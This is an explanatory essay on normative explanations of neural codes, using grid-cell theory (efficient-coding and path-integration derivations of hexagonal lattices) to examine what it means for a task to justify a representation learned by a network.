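# Normative explanations of neural codes: what grid-cell theory shows about justifying learned representations by their function

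## Grid cells, path integration and what a normative explanation claims

A normative explanation in neuroscience accounts for a feature of the brain by showing that it is the best available way to do a particular job. The feature is often a representation, or neural code, which is the pattern of activity that encodes a variable such as the animal's position. Researchers have developed this kind of explanation most fully for grid cells, and have argued over it for more than a decade. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of the points of a hexagonal lattice covering the space it explores, and it is not obvious why a brain should encode position this way.

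Artificial neural networks also form representations, and they are trained by explicit optimisation. The same reasoning might therefore apply to them, so that we could infer how a network works from what it has learned to do. That inference has several steps, which are easy to confuse. Grid cells are a good case for separating them because we can compare derivations, trained networks and recordings from animals.

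### Place cells and grid cells

In 1971, while recording from the hippocampus of rats moving freely around a room, John O'Keefe found place cells, neurons that each fire only when the animal is in one or a few particular places. Together they form a map of the room. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group in Trondheim found grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which supplies input to the hippocampus. O'Keefe received half of the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine and the Mosers shared the other half, for discovering what the Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) described as "cells that constitute a positioning system in the brain".

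Earlier recordings had shown entorhinal neurons firing in several separate patches, but the boxes were too small to reveal a pattern. In *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005) let rats run in a larger circular enclosure, two metres across, and marked each spot where a given cell fired. The marks clustered at the corners of equilateral triangles that tiled the whole floor, so each cluster had six neighbours at equal distance. That distance ranged from 39 to 73 centimetres across cells, but varied by only about 3 centimetres within one cell's lattice. In a bigger enclosure, a cell had more firing patches at the same density, so the lattice did not stretch to fit the room.

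*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews two decades of theory and identifies four facts that a theory should explain. The best known is that single cells fire in a hexagonal pattern. The other three concern how the cells relate to one another.

Grid cells come in modules, which are groups of cells whose lattices share spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Cells that Hafting and colleagues recorded on the same electrode had nearly the same spacing, and their orientations differed by about two degrees, but their lattices had different offsets. The offsets were spread evenly, so even a small group of cells covered the entire floor.

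An animal also has several modules, each with its own lattice. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats, with up to 186 in one animal. Spacing jumped between a few distinct values along the entorhinal cortex rather than growing smoothly. They found at most four or five modules in any rat, and on average each module's spacing was about 1.42 times that of the next smaller one. The evidence for modules is stronger than the evidence for a constant ratio. Dorrell and Whittington point out that recording several modules at once is difficult, and models without a constant ratio also appear to fit the measurements.

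Finally, each module has its own population of conjunctive cells, which fire on a lattice like ordinary grid cells, but only when the animal is heading in a particular direction. No normative model yet accounts for all four facts together, mainly because of the conjunctive cells.

### Path integration

Path integration means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. McNaughton, Battaglia and colleagues (2006), in *Path integration and the neural basis of the ‘cognitive map’*, describe it as the integration of linear and angular self-motion without external cues, and suggest that the medial entorhinal cortex performs some of the essential computations. Part of the evidence came from the original recordings, in which Hafting and colleagues switched off the lights for half an hour and found that the lattices kept their spacing, although the firing patches wandered somewhat.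 When they rotated a cue card on the wall by 90 degrees, the lattices of all 24 recorded cells rotated with it. Landmarks therefore seem to set the lattice's position and orientation, while self-motion maintains it.

The computation itself is short to state. Let *x* be the animal's position and *g(x)* the list of firing rates, one number per neuron, that encodes it. When the animal takes a step Δ*x*, the activity has to change accordingly:

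*g(x)* → *g(x + Δx)*

The brain has access to *x* only through its current activity, *g(x)*, and it receives a signal about the movement, *Δx*. There must therefore be some rule *f* with *g(x + Δx) = f(g(x), Δx)*, and the same rule must work wherever the animal is.

How complicated *f* must be depends on the code. In a corridor with twelve spots, numbered 0 to 11, a place code needs twelve cells, one per spot, and the rule for a step to the right is to switch on the next cell. This rule is simple, but the number of cells grows with the length of the corridor. Four cells would be enough if each spot had its own arbitrary combination of active cells, since four on-off cells have sixteen combinations. But the rule would then have to store separately, for every combination, which one comes next.

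Suppose one grid-cell module has three cells, numbered 0 to 2, whose activity repeats every three spots, and another has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, whose activity repeats every four. Spot 7 then activates cell 1 in the first module and cell 3 in the second (the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4). A step to the right moves each module along by one, so the first moves to cell 2 and the second wraps round to cell 0, which is the pattern for spot 8. Seven cells are enough to give each of twelve spots its own pattern, and the rule "move each module along by one" is the same everywhere. Dorrell and Whittington use the two-dimensional version of this argument to show that shifted copies are useful because, within a module, the active cell and the step together determine which cell should fire next. The argument suggests that grid cells are a sensible design, but it does not yet show that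 they are the best one.

### Networks, training and two ways of looking inside

An artificial neural network consists of units, each with a numerical activity, and weights that set how strongly units influence one another. Training starts from an objective, a number that measures the network's performance, such as the average error in its position estimates. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in many small steps, each chosen to improve that number. The designer specifies the output the network should produce, called the readout target, but usually doesn't specify the activity of the internal units, so any code that appears in them results from training.

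A recurrent network feeds its own activity back into itself at each moment, which makes it a natural model of path integration. In the standard form, which Dorrell and Whittington give in slightly different notation, the update is

*g(t+1) = σ(W g(t) + M a(t) + b)*

Here *g(t)* is the list of unit activities at time *t*, *a(t)* is the movement, *W* and *M* are tables of weights, and *b* is a list of constants. The function σ is a simple one applied to each unit. Often it replaces negative values with zero, so that activities, like firing rates, cannot be negative. The equation has the same form as the rule *f* above. Researchers feed such a network a sequence of movements, train it to report the resulting positions, and then plot each unit's activity against position, as they would for a neuron in a rat. The details vary between studies. For instance, some networks have to output coordinates,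 and others simulated place-cell activity.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, instead take in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that list and adds its result back. Some layers bring in information from other tokens, and others process each token on its own. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones through the residual stream, so researchers usually look for representations there. The basic training objective is to predict the next token.

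Linear probes and ablation are two common tools for examining a trained network. A linear probe is a weighted sum of unit activities, fitted to read off a variable such as position. If the probe works on data it was not fitted to, the activity contains the variable in an easily readable form, though the variable may have no effect on the output. Ablation means silencing chosen units and measuring the change in performance. A large drop is evidence that the network depended on those units for the task, but silencing them can also disrupt the rest of the network, and performance may not drop at all if the network has spare copies of them.

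### Objective, constraints and a claim of optimality

*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) sorts theories by the kind of question they answer. A descriptive theory answers a "what" question, for example by stating that a cell fires on a hexagonal lattice. A mechanistic theory answers a "how" question by showing which connections between cells produce the lattice. A normative theory answers a "why" question and starts from the goal of the computation, the top level in David Marr's scheme.

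Stated precisely, a normative explanation has three parts. It needs an objective *L(g)*, here written as a cost, so that lower is better. It needs constraints, which limit the codes under consideration to some set *C*. And it makes a claim of optimality, namely that the code in the actual system is, at least approximately,

*g\* = argmin L(g), over all g in C*

that is, the code in *C* with the lowest cost. For grid cells, Dorrell and Whittington favour an objective that measures how well position can be recovered from the activity. Their constraints are that firing rates are limited and never negative, and that an update rule *f* exists. Path integration therefore enters as a restriction on the admissible codes.

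### Five conditions

If someone proves that a certain code is *g\**, five conditions must still hold before we can conclude that the network works this way, and a proof can establish only some of them.

1. Objective: the stated objective and constraints are the ones that actually shaped the system.
2. Optimality: the code really is the best one for that objective under those constraints.
3. Uniqueness: no other code does equally well, apart from harmless variants such as a shift of the whole map.
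4. Reachability: training, or evolution and learning in an animal, actually arrives at the optimal code.
5. Use: the network relies on the code to perform the task, as opposed to merely containing it.

The objective is the hardest to check from the outside, because changing the objective can always repair a poor fit. Levenstein and colleagues describe a series of studies in which foraging rodents stayed at reward sites longer than they would have if they were maximising food. Adding a hidden cost to the objective made the behaviour optimal. That addition would be weak evidence on its own, but later recordings and behavioural work independently supported it by linking the cost to something like regret at leaving an option.

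A small change to the objective can greatly change a network's internal activity. In *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, Koren and Panzeri (2026) optimised some networks of spiking neurons for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and low energy use by spikes. Both kinds tracked the incoming signal about equally well, but the variance of spike counts across trials was about half the mean in the networks optimised for accuracy alone and about equal to the mean in the others. Only the second figure resembles sensory cortex. An observer could not have told from good performance which objective had been used. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, a 2021 paper that infers the objective from recorded activity, sensibly proposes checking whether an objective inferred in one context predicts the neural responses in another.

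Optimality is always relative to *C*, the set of codes being compared. Early work on grid cells assumed several modules of cells that fire in a lattice, then showed that the hexagonal lattice was the best one. That result holds for lattices, but it doesn't show whether a hexagonal code is better than codes without a lattice, because the work didn't compare them.

Uniqueness often fails because many objectives depend only on the distances between activity patterns, meaning how far *g(x)* is from *g(x′)* for each pair of positions. If all the patterns are rotated together, replacing every *g(x)* by *Qg(x)*, where *Q* is a rotation in the space of unit activities, these distances stay the same. But each unit's activity becomes a mixture of what several units did before, and a hexagonal map may become shapeless. Such an objective therefore scores grid cells and their mixtures equally. The constraint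 that rates cannot be negative typically breaks the tie, because most rotations violate it. Dorrell and Whittington find that successful theories always include some such constraint, on rates or on weights. If an artificial network's units can take negative values, we would need some other reason to expect any particular unit to be meaningful.

Reachability concerns whether a search process finds the optimum, which evolution is not guaranteed to do. Levenstein and colleagues give the example of the mammalian eye, where the light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerve fibres that carry their signals, and the fibres leave a blind spot where they exit. The octopus has a lens eye without this flaw, so a better design was possible but mammals did not evolve it. Gradient-based training can likewise settle on a code that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. When several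 codes perform equally well, the choice between them depends on the inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture, the initial weights or the training method favours one solution over the others. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* also warns that its method could give misleading results if a network is only approximately optimal.

People often assume that a system uses the codes it develops, but a similar-looking code can meet this condition in one system and fail it in another. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* (2024) clearly states the usual inference: if optimising a model for a task makes a biological feature appear in it, this is "a compelling argument that that feature is contributing to the system performance". That is a reasonable first guess, but Dorrell and Whittington report that some recurrent networks develop grid-like units during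 training and can still path-integrate without them, because other units perform the computation. In mice, a genetic manipulation that disrupted grid cells while sparing other spatial cells also impaired path integration, which suggests that mice do use their grid cells for this task.

A derivation cannot show whether a trained network uses the code it displays. In the derivation, position is stored only in *g*, so the update rule must act on the optimal code. A trained network has hundreds or thousands of units, and some may display the code while others carry out the computation.

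### Three senses of "justify"

When someone says that a task justifies a learned representation, they may mean any of three things.

Researchers who give a normative account may mean that the task explains why the code is there. For this to be true, the objective must be the right one, the code must be optimal for it, and training must have found the code because it was good. The explanation is more complete if only one code is optimal. If ten codes tie for best, the task explains why the network has one of the ten, but something else, probably the inductive bias, has to explain which one. The explanation doesn't strictly require that the code be used in the computation the researcher was interested in, since the code may be present because the readout target required it.

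People who offer a normative explanation may mean it as a prediction of the code, made before looking inside the system. For this, it matters most that the optimum is unique and that the system can reach it. The objective and constraints also have to be fixed in advance, so a repair like the one in the foraging studies doesn't count as a prediction until it is tested on new data. Even a correct prediction can rest on the wrong objective, since two different objectives may have the same optimum.

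They may also mean warrant, a reason to treat the code as what the network computes with. Warrant depends only on whether the network uses the code. A careful ablation can show that a network depends on a clumsy code no theorist would have derived, and an elegant code backed by a proof may turn out to be unused. Someone who reads a variable from a network's activity and expects the network's behaviour to follow that reading needs warrant, because successfully predicting the code would only tell them where to look.

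## Derivations from coding efficiency alone

In theories of efficient coding, the best code is the one that represents position most accurately with a limited number of cells or a limited amount of firing, regardless of how the brain would update it when the animal moves. If grid cells were the best code in this sense, we would not need path integration to explain them. Several derivations do produce hexagonal patterns this way, but each depends heavily on an additional assumption.

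### Counting positions

The corridor in the previous section had one module of three cells and one of four, which together labelled twelve spots. Adding a module of five cells, whose activity repeats every five spots, lets the corridor grow to 60 spots. The three modules first return to their starting cells together after 60 spots, because 60 is the smallest number divisible by 3, 4 and 5. By the same remainder rule, spot 37 activates cells 1, 1 and 2 of the three modules, and no other spot below 60 has that combination. Twelve cells now label 60 spots, whereas twelve place cells would label twelve.

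*What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) quantifies this advantage by taking the recorded firing patterns as given and calculating how much they could convey about position. In the idealised corridor, five modules with periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 label 1,007,760 positions with only 80 cells. The number of positions grows exponentially with the number of modules, while each extra place cell adds only one.

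Real periods are not whole numbers, and noisy neurons encode the animal's phase (its position within one period) only roughly. This can greatly shorten the range over which positions can be told apart. With periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres, the exact phases do not repeat for more than 23 metres. But after 108 centimetres all three are within a centimetre of where they started, so a readout with an uncertainty of one centimetre would confuse the two places. Fiete and colleagues therefore computed the range numerically. Twelve modules with periods from 30 to 74 centimetres, each read to a fifth of its period, covered 2 kilometres at a resolution of 6 centimetres. They estimated that covering a square 2 kilometres on a side would take about 50,000 grid cells. With place cells that have one field each, it would take some 10 billion, while a rat's hippocampus has only about a million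 neurons.

Twelve modules is a generous assumption, since recordings have found only a handful. In these simulations each added module multiplied the range by about 2.7, so using five modules instead of twelve would reduce it about a thousandfold, from 2 kilometres to 2 metres. Reading the phases more precisely would recover some of the lost range.

A code this compact is also fragile. In the 60-spot corridor, spot 0 activates cell 0 in every module. If the five-cell module slips by one cell, the pattern becomes the one for spot 36. Fiete and colleagues point out that spare capacity can help. An animal that never leaves spots 0 to 11 would know that a reading of 36 is a mistake.

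### Tuning a code that is already modular

In *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015) assumed a modular grid code and looked for the lattice and periods that need the fewest neurons for a given resolution, with a range equal to the largest period. Their theory predicts a triangular lattice (also called hexagonal) and a constant ratio between neighbouring periods. The predicted ratio is √e for idealised neurons and between 1.4 and 1.7 for realistic ones.

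A simple count of cells gives the idealised ratio. Suppose each module narrows the position down by a factor *r* in both directions, which takes about *r*² cells. A total factor of *R* then takes ln *R* / ln *r* modules, so the number of cells is proportional to *r*² / ln *r*. This is smallest when ln *r* = 1/2, or *r* = √e ≈ 1.65. But the minimum is shallow. The count is only about 6 per cent higher at the ratio of 1.42 that Stensola and colleagues measured, or at a ratio of 2. Agreement between theory and data is less impressive when such different ratios need nearly the same number of cells.

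The best choice of periods also depends on the objective. Wei's group limited the code's range to one large period, so their smaller modules only refine the position. Fiete's group let the range extend far beyond every period, which works well with periods of similar size. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* (Vágó and Ujfalussy, 2018) later studied codes for unbounded environments and found that, without noise, the range depends very sensitively on the periods. With noise, this sensitivity fades as modules are added, and with a realistic number of modules even randomly chosen periods come close to the optimum. If so, coding range cannot explain why a rat has its particular periods.

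Mathis, Herz and Stemmler compared grid codes with place codes in 2012. According to Dorrell and Whittington, this line of work showed that a grid code with several modules encodes position more accurately than place cells do, and that the hexagonal lattice is the best lattice. It is best because circles pack most densely in a plane when their centres form a hexagonal lattice.

As noted earlier, such comparisons leave out other kinds of code. In the corridor example, the modular code has three cells active at any spot, one from each module, which allows 60 patterns. If any three of the twelve cells could be active together, there would be 220 patterns, enough to label more than three times as many spots with the same number of cells and the same amount of firing. So grid cells can have more capacity than place cells and still be far from the best code for capacity. To show that grid cells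 are optimal, a derivation has to compare them with other kinds of code as well.

### Similarity matching yields place cells

Sengupta and colleagues did this in 2018, in work that Dorrell and Whittington describe. They assumed no lattice and no modules. Their objective, similarity matching, is to make the activity patterns for two positions similar when the positions themselves are similar. In slightly simplified notation, the code should maximise

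*∬ (s(x, x′) − α) g(x)·g(x′) dp(x) dp(x′)*

with a fixed overall level of activity and no negative rates. Here *s(x, x′)* is the similarity of two positions, which falls with distance, α is a threshold, and *p* is how often the animal visits each position. The product *g(x)·g(x′)* measures how much the two activity patterns overlap.

The bracket is positive for nearby positions, so overlap raises the score, and negative for distant ones, so overlap lowers it. Since rates cannot be negative, overlap cannot go below zero, and two distant positions contribute most to the score when they have no active cells in common. A grid cell lowers the score because it fires in many distant places and makes them all overlap, while a cell with one compact field avoids this penalty. Sengupta's group proved that, with infinitely many neurons, such place cells are the optimal nonnegative code.

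Dorrell and Whittington repeated the optimisation numerically with few neurons instead of an unlimited number, and this objective still gave place cells. They also tried an objective that gives no further credit for separating positions the code already tells apart. This produced cells with several irregularly scattered fields, much like the arbitrary triples in the corridor. Neither objective gave grid cells, so deriving a hexagonal lattice requires more than nonnegative rates and accurate coding.

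### Principal components yield hexagons

In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs* (2016), Dordek, Soudry and colleagues simulated an animal wandering randomly around a square box. Its position drove 625 place-like inputs, which fed a single output cell. A learning rule strengthened each connection when its input and the output were active together, while keeping the total strength fixed. This rule is known to find the first principal component of the inputs, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation in them.

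The output cell's map became a square lattice when weights could take either sign, and a hexagonal one when they had to be zero or positive, like the mainly excitatory connections from hippocampus to entorhinal cortex. The group measured hexagonal symmetry with a grid score, which is high when a map matches itself after rotation by 60 or 120 degrees but not by 30, 90 or 150. Over about 1,500 runs, the score averaged 1.07 with the constraint and 0.30 without it.

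The inputs also had to average to zero over space or time. The hexagons did not appear with ordinary place fields, which are shaped like a Gaussian bump and never go below zero. They did appear with centre-surround inputs, in which a ring of negative values around the bump cancels it out.

The mathematical explanation came from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, and in a fuller version from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. In their setting the place cells are the readout target and the hidden units have to reproduce them, but the mathematics is nearly the same. Let *P* be a table of target activities, with one row per position and one column per place cell. Let *g* now be the map of a single hidden unit, a column with one number per position (in the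 previous section *g(x)* listed all the units at one position). The problem is to

minimise *‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g)*, subject to *gᵀg = 1*

The row *gᵀP* contains the best readout weights for that unit, so *g gᵀP* is the closest the unit can come to the target on its own. The first term is the squared error that remains. The second term, σ(*g*), penalizes negative activity. The condition *gᵀg = 1* fixes the size of the map.

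**From error to similarity.** Expanding the first term with *gᵀg = 1* gives *‖P‖² − gᵀΣg*, where Σ = *PPᵀ*. Since *‖P‖²* does not depend on *g*, minimizing the error means maximizing *gᵀΣg*. Each entry of Σ measures how similar the target activity is at two positions. Without the σ term, the best map is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, the map that Σ stretches the most without changing its shape.

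**From similarity to waves.** If place fields cover the room evenly, the similarity of two positions depends only on the displacement between them. Applying Σ to a map is then like blurring a picture. The new value at each point is a weighted sum of the values around it, with the same weights everywhere. Applying Σ to a plane wave, a regular pattern of parallel stripes, gives back the same wave with a different height. Plane waves are therefore the eigenvectors of Σ, exactly in a room without edges and approximately in a box. A wave's frequency, *k*, is an arrow that points across the stripes and is longer when they are closer together. The wave's eigenvalue is the power of a single place field at *k*, meaning the squared strength of that wave in the field's shape.

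**A ring of equal solutions.** A round place field has the same power in every direction, so its power depends only on the length of *k*. If the power is greatest at some length *k\**, all waves whose *k* has that length are equally good, and their frequencies form a ring. Any mixture of these waves also leaves the same error. Two waves at right angles add up to a square lattice, three at 60 degrees can produce a hexagonal one, and many at random produce shapeless blobs. So far the derivation meets the optimality condition but not the uniqueness condition, because the task fixes the pattern's spacing but not its form.

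**The cubic term determines which mixture is best.** Sorscher and colleagues approximate the cost σ by a cubic polynomial in *g*. Only the cubic term differs between mixtures, and it depends on the average of *g*³ over the room. The product of three waves averages to zero unless the arrows representing their frequencies add up to zero. Three arrows of equal length can do this only if they form an equilateral triangle. The best map therefore consists of three waves of equal strength whose stripes run at 60 degrees to one another, and when their peaks coincide they form a hexagonal lattice.

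We can check this by comparing how far the simplest patterns dip below zero. Three waves of height 1 at these angles add up to a hexagonal pattern that rises to 3 but falls only to −1.5. Two waves at right angles add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. After scaling to equal variance, the hexagonal pattern dips to −1.22, a single set of stripes to −1.41 and the square pattern to −2. The hexagonal pattern therefore needs the least correction to become nonnegative.

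The proof holds in the limit where the cost is weak. The problem is much harder when negative weights are strictly banned, and for that case Dordek and colleagues combined partial proofs with numerical searches. In their units, no square or striped map can score above 0.25 on the objective, and they found a hexagonal map that scores 0.2558, so hexagons beat squares and stripes by about 2 per cent in their simplified setting. Despite the small margin, their network reached hexagons from every starting point they tried, including squares and stripes. This is evidence that learning can reach the hexagonal solution, at least for one output cell and this learning rule.

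The argument also works without nonnegativity, because any cost with a cubic term treats a map and its negative differently and so has the same effect. Solving for the weights instead of the activities gives an equation of the same form, which is why Dordek's constraint on weights and Sorscher's constraint on rates have similar results. A hexagonal lattice is therefore poor evidence about which constraint produced it.

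The theory is "unified" because it also connects to older models of how a circuit could generate grid patterns. If we improve *g* by small steps, ignoring σ for the moment, it changes according to

*dg/dt = −λg + Σg*

where λ keeps the map from growing without limit. Activity at one position strengthens activity at similar positions and suppresses it at dissimilar ones. Equations of this kind describe how stripes and spots form in physical systems. With rectification added, Sorscher and colleagues showed in 2019, the equation has the same resting states as a standard recurrent model of grid cells, with Σ in the place of the connections between neurons. But the equation for learning describes positions in a room, and the one for the circuit describes neurons on a sheet. The shared mathematics explains why hexagons appear in both, without showing that the circuit came about by optimising the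 coding objective.

### What the centre-surround shape contributes

The ring exists only if a place field has its greatest power away from frequency zero. A small calculation shows how much this depends on the field's shape. Take a two-dimensional Gaussian bump of width 1 and total mass 1. Its strength at frequency *k* is e^(−*k*²/2), which is greatest at zero and falls steadily. There is no ring. Now subtract a Gaussian of width 2, also with mass 1. The strength becomes

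*e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²)*

The two terms cancel at *k* = 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(3*k*²/2) = 4, so the peak is at *k* ≈ 0.96. The corresponding hexagonal lattice has a spacing of 4π/(√3 *k*), about 7.5 times the width of the inner Gaussian. Dordek and colleagues found nearly the same factor when they varied the size of the place fields in their simulations. The inner width would have to be between 5 and 10 centimetres to match the spacings of 39 to 73 centimetres that Hafting and colleagues recorded.

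The cancellation at zero requires equal masses. If the outer Gaussian has some other mass, power at zero frequency returns:

| Mass of the outer Gaussian | Power at *k* = 0 | Strongest frequency | Power there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single Gaussian) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ring remains under a moderate imbalance, for masses from roughly 0.25 to 1.4, and outside that range zero frequency dominates again. It is easy to leave the range by accident, because in two dimensions a Gaussian twice as wide has to be a quarter as high to have the same mass. Making it half as high, which would be right in one dimension, gives the case in the last row.

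When zero frequency is strongest, the best single map is flat, and the next best are the slowest waves that fit into the box. In a square box these waves run parallel to the walls, and together they make a square lattice. Sorscher and colleagues use this to explain why networks with broad Gaussian targets develop square grids. The spacing of this lattice depends on the size of the box, whereas the lattices Hafting's group recorded did not expand with the room.

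The shape of the box can also produce a result that resembles a biological finding. When Dordek's group computed further components, they found two sets of hexagonal maps whose spacings differed by a factor of about 1.4, close to the measured 1.42. But only certain frequencies fit into a square box with periodic edges, and these are 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8 times the lowest. Several of these differ by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Sorscher and colleagues traced apparent ratios of 1.4 in their own simulations to this restriction, and doubted that it explains the spacing in animals. Dordek's group also never found more than two such sets, fewer than a rat has.

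The whole derivation therefore depends on the target. Dorrell and Whittington object that recorded place cells look more like plain Gaussians than like centre-surround fields, and that many targets that are more realistic don't produce the ring. Dordek's group suggested that inhibition between neighbouring grid cells, or a gradual adaptation of their firing, might remove the average from their input. Either is possible but would need its own evidence, as the hidden cost in the foraging studies did. Whether full recurrent networks trained to path-integrate follow the theory is a separate, experimental question.

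### Preserving distances

A different objective seems at first to avoid place-cell targets altogether. It asks that distances between activity patterns match distances in the room, at least for short steps:

*‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s ‖Δx‖*

with the same scale *s* everywhere and in every direction. A code with this property is a conformal isometry. It sounds like a natural demand on a map, since equal steps should make equal differences. In 2024 Pettersen and colleagues optimised such a code without any path integration. For each pair of positions at distance *d* they penalised the mismatch

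*e^(−d²/2ℓ²) (d − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²*

The first factor gives less weight to pairs that are farther apart, so the code has to preserve distances only within a neighbourhood of size about ℓ. The group also fixed the overall size of each activity pattern, forbade negative rates and added a term that depends on the summed firing rates. The units developed hexagonal firing patterns, and ℓ controlled their spacing.

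Dorrell and Whittington argue that this is the ring in another form. A code of just two units, cos(*kx*) and sin(*kx*), shows why. Its patterns for two positions a distance *d* apart differ by 2|sin(*kd*/2)|. For positions one unit apart, the difference is only 0.1 when *k* = 0.1, because the wave hardly changes over that distance. At *k* = 2π it is zero, because the wave has completed a full cycle and both positions have the same pattern. Only frequencies in between separate the positions reasonably well. Waves much slower than 1/ℓ are useless within the neighbourhood, and fast ones make nearby positions look too different or distant ones too alike. When the reviewers plotted the penalty for codes with a single frequency in two dimensions, it was lowest on a ring whose radius shrank as ℓ grew. The objective acts as a band-pass filter, letting through a middle range of frequencies, just as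 the centre-surround target does.

This reading predicts place cells when ℓ is large, because if the neighbourhood is bigger than the whole room, all pairs count about equally and the objective becomes a form of similarity matching. The reviewers ran this case and got place cells. So whether preserving distances leads to grid cells or place cells depends on a length that the modeller picks, and a normative explanation would have to account for where the animal gets that length. The band-pass argument alone also does not explain why hexagons appear when the additional term uses the plain sum of the rates but not when it uses the sum of their squares.

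### Lattices that do not line up

All these derivations mainly concern the map of a single unit. The evidence from animals is about populations, and the theories fail to match it in the same way. The lattices in a real module are aligned. Dorrell and Whittington report that in populations that come from nonnegative principal components or from distance preservation, the lattices fall into two groups whose orientations differ by about 30 degrees. Nobody has observed this pattern in an animal.

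Every rotation of the triangle of frequencies around the ring does equally well, so the objective doesn't tie one unit's orientation to another's. The square box may explain why their orientations so often differ by 30 degrees. The box looks the same after a 90-degree turn, and because a hexagonal lattice repeats every 60 degrees, turning it by 90 degrees has the same effect as turning it by 30. Each hexagonal solution in a square box therefore has an equally good counterpart rotated by 30 degrees. In very large boxes, where the walls no longer matter, Dordek and colleagues expect separate runs to settle on all orientations equally often, so the lattices would not line up there either.

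Other efficient-coding models derive hexagons from dense packing, without any ring. Mok and Love, for example, treat place cells as the centres of clusters that divide up space, and a grid cell as a measure of how close the animal is to the nearest centre. Evenly spread clusters form a hexagonal lattice. But this doesn't explain why there should be a family of cells with shifted versions of the lattice, and the reviewers find the same gap in the other models of this type.

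A cleverer coding objective probably could not fill this gap, because shifted copies encode position wastefully. Suppose we have three cells for a corridor. If they form a module of period three, they produce only three different patterns, and all of them respond identically at spots 0, 3 and 6. If instead one cell fires at every third spot, one at every fourth and one at every fifth, all eight combinations of on and off occur, and each cell can distinguish some of the spots that another cannot. In two dimensions, rotating or rescaling the lattices of individual cells has a similar benefit. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that breaking up a module usually improves the code, and that lattices line up in these models only when the code must also support path integration.

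## Derivations that also require path integration

Shifted copies of one lattice encode position inefficiently, but they make the code easy to update when the animal moves. In the corridor of 60 spots, spot 17 activates cell 2 in the three-cell module, cell 1 in the four-cell module and cell 2 in the five-cell module. A step to the right activates cells 0, 2 and 3, the pattern for spot 18. Twelve links, each from one cell to the next in its module, are enough to update the code for this step from any spot. If each spot had an arbitrary triple of the twelve cells, the network would need 60 separate rules for the same step, and the rules for visited spots would not determine the rule for a spot the animal had never visited.

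### The update as a matrix

It is not enough to demand that some update rule *f* exists. If every position has its own pattern, there is always a rule, if only a long list of which pattern follows which. To favour modules, a derivation has to demand a simple rule. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, and Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, analyse the case in which each step Δ*x* has its own matrix, a table of weights that acts on the activity in the same way wherever the animal is:

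*g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)*, for every *x*

For one step to the right in the corridor, *W* is a matrix of zeros and ones that implements the twelve links. Arbitrary codes usually cannot satisfy the equation. Suppose the active cells at four spots are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The first two patterns have the same sum as the last two, since each pair contains all four cells once. Multiplying by a matrix preserves this equality, so it would also have to hold for the patterns reached after every further step, which is almost never true of patterns picked at random.

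The matrices must also combine as movements do. Gao and colleagues require the matrix for two steps together to equal the product of the matrices for each step, and the matrix for standing still to leave the pattern unchanged. Going east and then north leads to the same place as going north and then east, so the order of multiplication cannot matter.

This leaves few possibilities. Matrices that can act in any order share the same independent parts, and under repeated steps a part can grow, shrink, rotate or stay constant. A part that grew would drive firing rates past any limit, and one that shrank on the way east would grow on the way west. So only rotation and constancy remain. For two units, a rotating part looks like this:

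*g(x) = (cos kx, sin kx)*

A step Δ*x* turns the pair through the angle *k*Δ*x*, whatever *x* is. The whole code must therefore be a mixture of waves and a constant:

*g(x) = a₀ + Σ [a_d sin(k_d·x) + b_d cos(k_d·x)]*

Here *a₀*, *a_d* and *b_d* are lists with one number per neuron, and the sum runs over the frequencies *k_d*. Each frequency takes up two dimensions of the activity and the constant takes up one, so *N* neurons can represent fewer than *N*/2 frequencies, which means at most 31 for 64 neurons. Dorrell and colleagues derive the formula for a torus, a surface that wraps round in both directions, and treat the animal's surroundings as a small patch of a very large torus.

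Units or directions that vary as waves in this way are called Fourier features. The waves here come from the update rule, not from the place-cell target as in the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, so the derivation does not need centre-surround place cells. But the formula alone doesn't produce grid cells, because random coefficients give shapeless maps, and even a code that is identical everywhere satisfies the equation.

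The weak point is the use of a separate weight matrix for every movement, which Dorrell and colleagues chose for mathematical convenience. Dorrell and Whittington concede that this is not particularly plausible biologically, although signals that gate connections according to the movement might approximate it.

### From waves to a module

The next step uses the constraint that firing rates cannot be negative. Dorrell and colleagues start with an objective that they themselves call bad, which is to make the average squared distance between activity patterns as large as possible:

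maximise *∬ ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² dx dx′*

Each neuron has a fixed budget of mean squared activity. The constant *a₀* uses up part of this budget without helping to separate positions, so the best code has the smallest constant that keeps all rates at or above zero.

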